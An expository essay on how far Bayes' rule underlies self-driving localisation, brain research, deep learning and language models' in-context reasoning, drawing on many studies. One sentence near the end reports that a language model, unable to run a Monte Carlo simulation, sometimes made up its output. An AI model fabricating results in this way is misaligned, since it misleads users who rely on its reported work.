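- Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a system from comma.ai that imitates human drivers. It practises inside a simulator that is itself a neural network, and the company has used the result on real roads.
- NVIDIA's Alpamayo, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, first writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network then turns random noise, step by step, into a planned path.
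- *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions in simulation after the company trained its driving network further by trial and error in a simulated world.

Waymo is wary of fully end-to-end driving systems, because a network that turns pixels straight into steering is hard to inspect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls detailed maps a powerful "prior", which sounds like McGrayne's account of a car that starts with a map and updates it. But Waymo also describes the map as one more input alongside the sensors, and a network can learn from examples how far to trust such an input without anyone writing down a prior distribution. In the next lesson, Waymo recommends using data to determine what matters "rather than brittle human priors", meaning engineers' assumptions.

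The Bayes filter is still used most visibly to work out where the vehicle is. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in Bot Auto's driverless trucks, which has been tested over more than a million kilometres of road. A Kalman filter predicts the truck's position 100 times a second from inertial sensors and corrects it ten times a second by matching a lidar scan to a stored map. For each match, the software tries 8,000 positions and headings near the predicted one. It scores them on the shape of the surroundings and the texture of the road, and adds up the scores as if every laser point were independent evidence, the same simplification that naive Bayes applies to words. A second filter smooths the result, using the truck's steering and acceleration commands to predict how it will move.

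Using two kinds of evidence helps because roads change. Roadside mowing can make the ground appear a metre lower, which distorts the shape score but not the texture score, while new lane markings distort only the texture score. The system never failed on 23 difficult stretches of highway, whereas Autoware and Apollo, two widely used open-source systems, failed on four and eleven of them. Because all three systems use similar filters, Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence that better measurements improve a Bayes filter, not that Bayes filters outperform other methods. Bayes' rule still helps some driverless vehicles find their place on a map, but it no longer explains how the leading ones recognise a cyclist or decide to let one pass.

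### The same average in the brain

McGrayne discusses the brain in the last part of her book, but she makes no claim in the two articles about how it works. She comes closest in *Mètode*, where she quotes Alan Krueger, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, as saying that we "intuitively use Bayes's rule every day". Krueger was writing about how firmly people should hold their opinions when they get new information, and McGrayne cites his remark as a sign of the rule's new popularity, not as evidence about neurons.

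The Bayesian brain hypothesis is the view that the brain represents uncertainty and combines expectation with sensation roughly according to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian efficient coding* traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, the 19th-century German scientist who saw perception as a kind of inference. The hypothesis would explain some illusions. For example, the inside of a hollow mask looks like a face bulging outwards, arguably because a lifetime of seeing ordinary faces has given the viewer a very strong prior.

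Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert, then at University College London, tested the hypothesis in 2004 with a task much like the car's. *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* describes how ten people reached for a target without being able to see their hand. A cursor represented the fingertip, but the computer shifted it to the right by a different amount each time. The shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, which was the prior the participants had to learn. Halfway through each reach, the cursor either appeared for a tenth of a second (sharp, blurred or very blurred) or stayed hidden. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the analysis used the last 1,000.

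If people combined the prior with what they saw as a Kalman filter would, their estimate of the shift should be:

estimate = 1 cm + w × (shift seen − 1 cm), where w = 0.25 / (0.25 + variance of vision)

The 0.25 is the prior's variance, 0.5 squared. It corresponds to the 4 in the car example, and the variance of vision corresponds to the 1. As the cursor becomes more blurred, w should shrink and the estimate should stay closer to 1 cm.

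The participants behaved this way. When they saw no cursor, they aimed an average of 0.97 cm to the left of the target, almost exactly cancelling the usual shift. The more blurred the cursor was, the less they relied on it. Körding and Wolpert calculated from the errors that the standard deviation of vision was 0.36 cm for the sharp cursor and 0.8 cm for the most blurred. Given those figures, a participant who sees the cursor 2 cm to the right should estimate the shift as about 1.66 cm when the cursor is sharp and 1.28 cm when it is most blurred.

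The design also ruled out two simpler explanations. If people had just corrected for whatever they saw, blur would have made their reaches more variable without pulling them towards 1 cm. If they had learned a fixed correction rule by trial and error, they could have learned it only from reaches with a sharp cursor, because only then did they see where the cursor ended up, and they would have applied the same rule when the cursor was blurred.

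The match is good but does not prove optimality, because Körding and Wolpert did not separately measure how uncertain each person's vision was. They inferred it by assuming that people were Bayesian, and they describe the match with the theory as qualitative. A second experiment, with six people and shifts that clustered around two values, also fitted the theory. It is weaker evidence in one respect, because participants saw the final position every time and could have learned the right corrections by practice.

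Other researchers have since replicated the main finding. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, a 2026 review, concludes that two decades of research on movement and perception have found human behaviour consistent with this kind of weighting.

### Can a prior explain anything?

Critics reply that a Bayesian model can be made to fit almost any behaviour if the researcher chooses the prior afterwards. In the car example, suppose someone sees an object at 12 m, with a variance of 1, and judges it to be at 11.6 m. A prior with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 explains the judgement exactly, but so does one with a mean of 8 and a variance of 9, or a mean of 11 and a variance of 1.5. Without an independent reason to choose one of these priors, calling the person Bayesian adds little to the observation that they said 11.6.

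The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love pressed this point in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They complained that many researchers assumed convenient priors without measuring the environment that supposedly produced them, and paid too little attention to how the mind carries out its calculations. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), arguing that researchers could adjust the prior, the likelihood and the assumed penalties for errors until the model fitted, and seldom checked whether a non-Bayesian model would fit as well.

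Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied the same year in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*. They said the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the models. Bayesian modelling is a framework for working out what follows from given assumptions, and using it does not require believing that people are optimal. Experiments can refute a particular model with a particular prior, but not the framework. This is a fair defence of the research. But if the framework can accommodate both good and bad reasoning, its success in fitting data is not much evidence that the brain is Bayesian.

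The objection has much less force against experiments that fix the prior in advance. Körding and Wolpert chose the distribution of shifts, and people's reliance on vision changed with blur in the direction the theory predicted. Liu, Zabicki and colleagues also controlled what people could expect in *Brain Dynamics Underlying Reaching Movements Under Uncertainty* (2026). A cue indicated which way 28 adults would probably have to reach, and its reliability varied between about 50% and 90%. The more reliable the cue had been, according to a model of each person's learning, the more reaching speed differed between correct and incorrect cues. This shows that people learn how far to trust a cue, although a non-Bayesian learner could do so too.

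### From behaviour to neurons

Behaviour that matches Bayes' rule does not show that neurons compute it. *Intelligent machines and the human brain*, a University of Edinburgh course handout, distinguishes what the brain computes from how it does so and which physical parts carry out the computation. It describes Bayesian models as very useful for studying what the brain computes, but says their implementation in the brain is "still very unclear".

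Some critics argue that Bayesian calculation would demand too much of the brain. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) points out that the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy, must often respond within milliseconds, and would need vast resources to represent probabilities over thousands of interacting quantities. Even twenty quantities with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to store a probability for each one. But the reaching task needs only a mean, a variance and one weighted average. The objection is strong against exact inference about everything at once, but the reaching experiments support only approximate inference about one thing at a time, against which it is weak.

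The broadest evidence from neurons comes from mice. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) analyses recordings that the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, made across the whole brain. The mice had to indicate whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or the right. For a stretch of trials it appeared on one side 80% of the time, then the favoured side switched. When the left is favoured, the prior odds of "left" are 4 to 1. If the pattern is faint and the visual evidence favours the right by only 2 to 1, Bayes' rule gives odds of 2 to 1 for "left", so the mouse should still choose left. If the pattern is clear and the evidence favours the right by 20 to 1, the mouse should choose right.

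*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* found that the mice learned which side was more likely and made better decisions as a result. At least 20% to 30% of brain regions carried information about the prior, including early visual areas and those that control movement. This fits a model in which regions pass Bayesian estimates back and forth better than one in which the prior matters only at the final decision. But a brain can carry a prior without multiplying it by a likelihood. A mouse that leaned towards the favoured side by a fixed amount, however clear the pattern, would also do better than one that ignored the odds.

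Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026), in *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference*, looked for this difference. They had already shown that people and monkeys use both Bayesian and non-Bayesian strategies to judge whether an object stayed still during a rapid eye movement. In the non-Bayesian strategy, the prior shifts the boundary between answering "moved" and "stayed still" but does not count for more when vision is less certain. Neurons in the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, encoded the prior for this simpler strategy but not for Bayesian inference. Another region may do the Bayesian calculation, but finding a prior in a group of neurons is not enough to show that they apply Bayes' rule.

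## Is deep learning Bayesian?

McGrayne's book came out in May 2011, shortly before machine learning changed direction. The networks that now translate text and drive Waymo's cars are products of deep learning. In deep learning, neural networks with many layers are trained on large amounts of data by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error. Most computer vision researchers had little interest in the approach until a deep network won a contest in 2012.

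### The 2012 contest

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program had five guesses for each picture and scored an error if none was right. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep network with 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their original paper, reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Many histories give 16.4%, the result without extra training images.) By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error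 rate fell to 6.7% that year and 3.57% the next. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

The argument in the contest was about whether people should design a vision system by hand or let a network learn everything from examples, not about Bayes' rule. Fisher vectors, among the strongest older methods, are even named after Ronald Fisher, the villain of McGrayne's story. In a prologue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that neural networks disappointed people in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

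### Is Bayes the foundation?

McGrayne applies her strongest word, "cornerstone", to robotics projects, and her 2015 article in *Mètode* does not mention neural networks. Others have gone further. The Incerto Podcast's introduction to an interview with the science writer Tom Chivers places Bayes' theorem "at the foundation of all of these LLM's" (large language models), though the wording is the show's, not Chivers's. *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI*, a 2022 paper, traces today's statistical machine learning to Laplace and Bayes, and adds that successes in deep learning helped it gain acceptance.

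This claim is defensible as intellectual history, since Laplace helped found the practice of learning from data with probabilities. But it has problems as a description of how deep learning works, starting with training.

A network that classifies pictures gives each possible label a probability. Training looks for the weights w that make this loss as small as possible, where x is a picture and y its correct label:

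loss = −log P(y₁ | x₁, w) − log P(y₂ | x₂, w) − … − log P(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Suppose there are three pictures, and the network gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 3.10, and the confident mistake adds the most to it. The probability of getting all three labels right is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, and −log 0.045 is also 3.10. Reducing the loss is therefore the same as making the observed labels more probable. This is maximum likelihood, the method that gave tails a probability of zero after three heads. The training program works out whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times, without using a prior or Bayes' rule at any step. Language models train in the same way, with the next word as the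 label.

Engineers do often add something that looks like a prior, a penalty of λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …) that discourages large weights. Suppose a Bayesian believes beforehand that each weight follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that prior by the likelihood and taking the negative logarithm gives:

−log P(w | data) = loss + (w₁² + w₂² + …)/(2σ²) + a constant

The penalty equals the negative logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant, with λ = 1/(2σ²), where σ is the prior's standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1 gives a λ of 0.5. A standard deviation of 0.1, which expresses a much firmer belief that the weights are small, gives a λ of 50.

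But training with the penalty finds only the highest point of the posterior. For the coin that came up heads three times, the Beta(5,2) posterior peaks at 0.8, although its mean is 0.71. Using only the peak gives a 0.64 chance of heads on both of the next two tosses, whereas averaging over the whole posterior gives 0.54. A network trained with a penalty therefore has a Bayesian interpretation but does not perform full Bayesian inference.

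### Averaging over every network

Full Bayesian inference would predict the label y of a new picture x like this:

P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | data) dw

The integral is the same kind of weighted average as for the coin, taken over every possible setting of the network's weights. If there were only three settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they might put the chance that a picture shows a cat at 95%, 60% and 10%. The most probable setting alone gives 95%. The average is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 68%, because it includes the lower predictions of the other two networks, which also fit the data fairly well.

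AlexNet has 60 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 60 million possible settings, a number about 18 million digits long. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random-walk method behind the Bayesian revival, avoids listing them all. But each stop on the walk is an entire network, an exact step requires a pass through all the training data, and every later prediction requires running all the saved networks. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, says that maximum likelihood scales to big networks and big data but Bayesian inference does not. The thesis also raises a difficulty with the prior. A doctor can say how common breast cancer is, but nobody knows what a single weight in a network does, so nobody has an informed belief about how large it should be.

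Researchers therefore use substitutes that take less computation. One fits a bell curve around a single trained setting of the network's weights. Another, the deep ensemble, trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions.

### Does doing it properly help?

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that averaging over a carefully sampled posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way. This was true of both tasks they tested, sorting small pictures into ten classes and judging whether film reviews were favourable. If the amount of computation were the only obstacle, the Bayesian average ought to have done better on small networks like these.

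Wenzel and colleagues could improve performance by "cooling" the posterior, which means raising it to the power 1/T for some temperature T below 1. A temperature of one tenth amounts to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match, although a Bayesian should count each piece of evidence only once. Yet in the picture task, performance improved markedly below one tenth, and even a temperature of one ten-thousandth beat both the true posterior and the single network. On artificial data drawn from the prior itself, the uncooled posterior did best. Bayes' rule worked correctly there, so the trouble with real data probably lay in the assumptions.

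Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a more exact sampler and far more computing power, running it on 512 of Google's specialised chips. For the ten-class pictures, sampling 720 networks took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data. Without cooling, averaging these networks beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks.

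They traced the earlier result largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training pictures. The copies give the network more evidence than the formula counts, so cooling may partly correct the count. With augmentation turned off, cooling was no longer needed. This answers the objection to the Bayesian posterior, but augmentation is one of the most useful techniques in computer vision, and there is no simple way to fit it into Bayes' rule.

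Izmailov and colleagues also found that the Bayesian average did poorly in unfamiliar conditions, where people most hope a Bayesian system will help. On pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions, it did worse than all the methods that need less computation, and on badly corrupted pictures it did worse than even a single ordinary network.

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that Bayesian deep learning is still worth pursuing because accuracy on large collections of images and text is the wrong test. They think it matters most for judging uncertainty, learning from small datasets and updating a model as new data arrive. They asked two chatbots whether a chemical formula for sulphuric acid stood for osmium tetroxide. Both wrongly answered yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. The example illustrates the problem of judging uncertainty,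 but it does not show that a Bayesian chatbot would have done better. Papamarkou and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main obstacle, and leave open whether any Bayesian method that is practical to run can beat deep ensembles.

Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, who support Bayesian deep learning, acknowledge in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* that it has often had less practical effect than promised. They report that supporters at a seminar in Germany in November 2024 debated the motion that Bayes' theorem is "broken" for making predictions with large models. One side argued that meaningful priors are lacking and that simpler methods take fewer resources, while the other blamed the implementations.

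Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They say that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training, but with a good starting point it now takes about as long as training did. Their evidence is a selection of recent results. In one from 2025, sampling the 73 million weights of an image classifier cut its average loss from 0.56 to 0.31, which is like raising the typical probability of the right answer from 57% to 73%. For another network, sampling was only slightly more accurate than an ensemble (91% versus 90%).

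The largest model in Sommer and Rügamer's selection is a version of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, of which the researchers sampled 218 million. It became much better at recognising unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English. Sommer and Rügamer make a good case that people have dismissed sampling too early, but the largest network in their selection that had all its weights sampled is only a little bigger than AlexNet.

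### Bayesian answers from ordinary training

A network that never uses Bayes' rule in training may still give answers close to the Bayesian ones. For example, a network could be trained to predict coin tosses from millions of short sequences, each from a different coin whose bias is drawn from a Beta(2,2) distribution. Of the sequences that begin with three heads, five sevenths will continue with a fourth. The loss is lowest when the network's probability matches that proportion, so a well-trained network will give a fourth head a probability of 5/7. A Bayesian with a Beta(2,2) prior would give the same answer, but the network gets that prior only through its training data.

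In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that something like this explains in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They assumed that every training document has a hidden concept, such as its subject and format, that shapes what comes next. To predict well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far:

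P(next word | prompt) = the sum, over concepts, of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose a prompt lists English words with their French equivalents, and the model initially assigns a 10% probability to the prompt being a translation list. If each pair is 20 times as likely in such a list as in any other text, the first pair raises the probability to 69% and the second to 98%. This would explain why a few examples are often enough. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can arise in this way under simplified assumptions, and produced it in small networks trained on artificial text.

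In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested real language models for a property of Bayesian reasoning. When the order of observations carries no information, as with coin tosses, a Bayesian expects new data to leave their prediction unchanged on average. After three heads, our Bayesian puts the chance of another head at 5/7. A fourth head would raise that to 6/8 and a tail would lower it to 5/8. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 5/7 × 6/8 + 2/7 × 5/8, which is 5/7 again. The language models' predictions drifted instead, and their uncertainty did not shrink as it should with more data. Falck and his co-authors concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

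Newer evidence on the other side comes from the internal activity of language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on sequences from 40 artificial processes. Each process produced symbols as it moved between hidden states, like a machine that drifts in and out of working order. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a posterior over the hidden states, as a Bayes filter does for a car's position. A simple weighted sum of the models' internal activity closely matched that posterior (between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect).

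Balcells and colleagues then altered the part of the models' activity that carried the posterior. The models predicted about as well as before after these changes, but much worse after comparison changes. This is stronger evidence than the mouse recordings give about brains, because the researchers intervened in the process instead of only observing it.

The two findings are compatible. Falck's test requires a model to ignore order, but order matters in the artificial processes, as it does in ordinary text. A model that has learned from text may treat coin tosses as though their order mattered too, which is the kind of mistake a Bayesian with the wrong prior would make. A critic could object, as with the brain, that almost any behavior can be described as Bayesian if the prior is flexible enough.

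In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested the probabilities that models state. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from eight possibilities by choosing among six experiments. It received the prior and all the relevant probabilities, so the correct posterior could be calculated after every result. Models that had to answer at once ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. When they could reason in writing first, recent models came very close to the correct posterior, and one matched the ideal Bayesian's success throughout.

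In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, identified that it needed a Monte Carlo simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes made up the output. When given a programming tool, it wrote the simulation and again matched the ideal.

These models are Bayesian in the sense that they use Bayes' rule as a step in a calculation, much as a student would, but the probabilities they give aren't necessarily Bayesian the rest of the time. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions about future events in separate conversations, the models' probabilities usually contradicted one another, for example by adding up to more than 100%. The two newer models mostly avoided this within a single conversation.

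Some researchers would rather build Bayesian reasoning in than hope that it emerges. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories according to their posterior probabilities. Bengio wants to make AI safer, and the system could act as a check on other AI systems. If a theory with a 10% posterior probability implies that a proposed action would be disastrous, averaging will reveal the danger, which a system that keeps only its best theory will miss. But the system's networks would have to learn to approximate an average over an enormous number of theories, a version of the problem that has held back Bayesian neural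 networks.

### Sparse data and abundant data

In *The theory that never died*, McGrayne writes that Bayes is "especially useful when data is sparse and uncertain", and that Fisher did not need it because he had precise records from his farm plots and breeding experiments. Having a lot of data may not make the prior unimportant in deep learning. The prior on a coin hardly matters after 300 tosses, but the prior on a network might still matter after a million pictures.

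A coin has one unknown, but AlexNet had 60 million unknown weights, or 50 for every training picture. Each label, chosen from 1,000, supplied about 10 bits of information, or roughly a fifth of a bit per weight. Krizhevsky and colleagues knew that this was too little. To reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common, they added shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. They also wrote that their model needed "lots of prior knowledge" to compensate for the data they lacked. Much of that knowledge came from the network's design, which applies the same small feature detectors all over a picture, on the assumption that an edge looks the same in one corner as in another.

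Deep learning therefore made prior assumptions without using an explicit prior over the weights. Consistent with this, Izmailov and colleagues tested three differently shaped priors on the weights and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews. They concluded that a network's design matters more than its prior.

Abundant data helps language models for a different reason. At the 2024 seminar, Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol argued that maximum likelihood is equivalent to Bayesian averaging as long as a model sees each training example only once. A network cannot have memorised a passage it has never seen, so each new passage is a fair test of how well it predicts, and a Bayesian would also want to improve on such tests. The argument is weaker when a model trains on the same text several times.

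It also does not cover the stage after the main training, when a company adapts a model to a special task with perhaps a few hundred examples. Data are sparse again there, and Aitchison and Papamarkou et al. both see this stage as a promising place for Bayesian methods. McGrayne's remark holds up well here, except that the engineers no longer have to invent their initial beliefs, because they can start from a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text.
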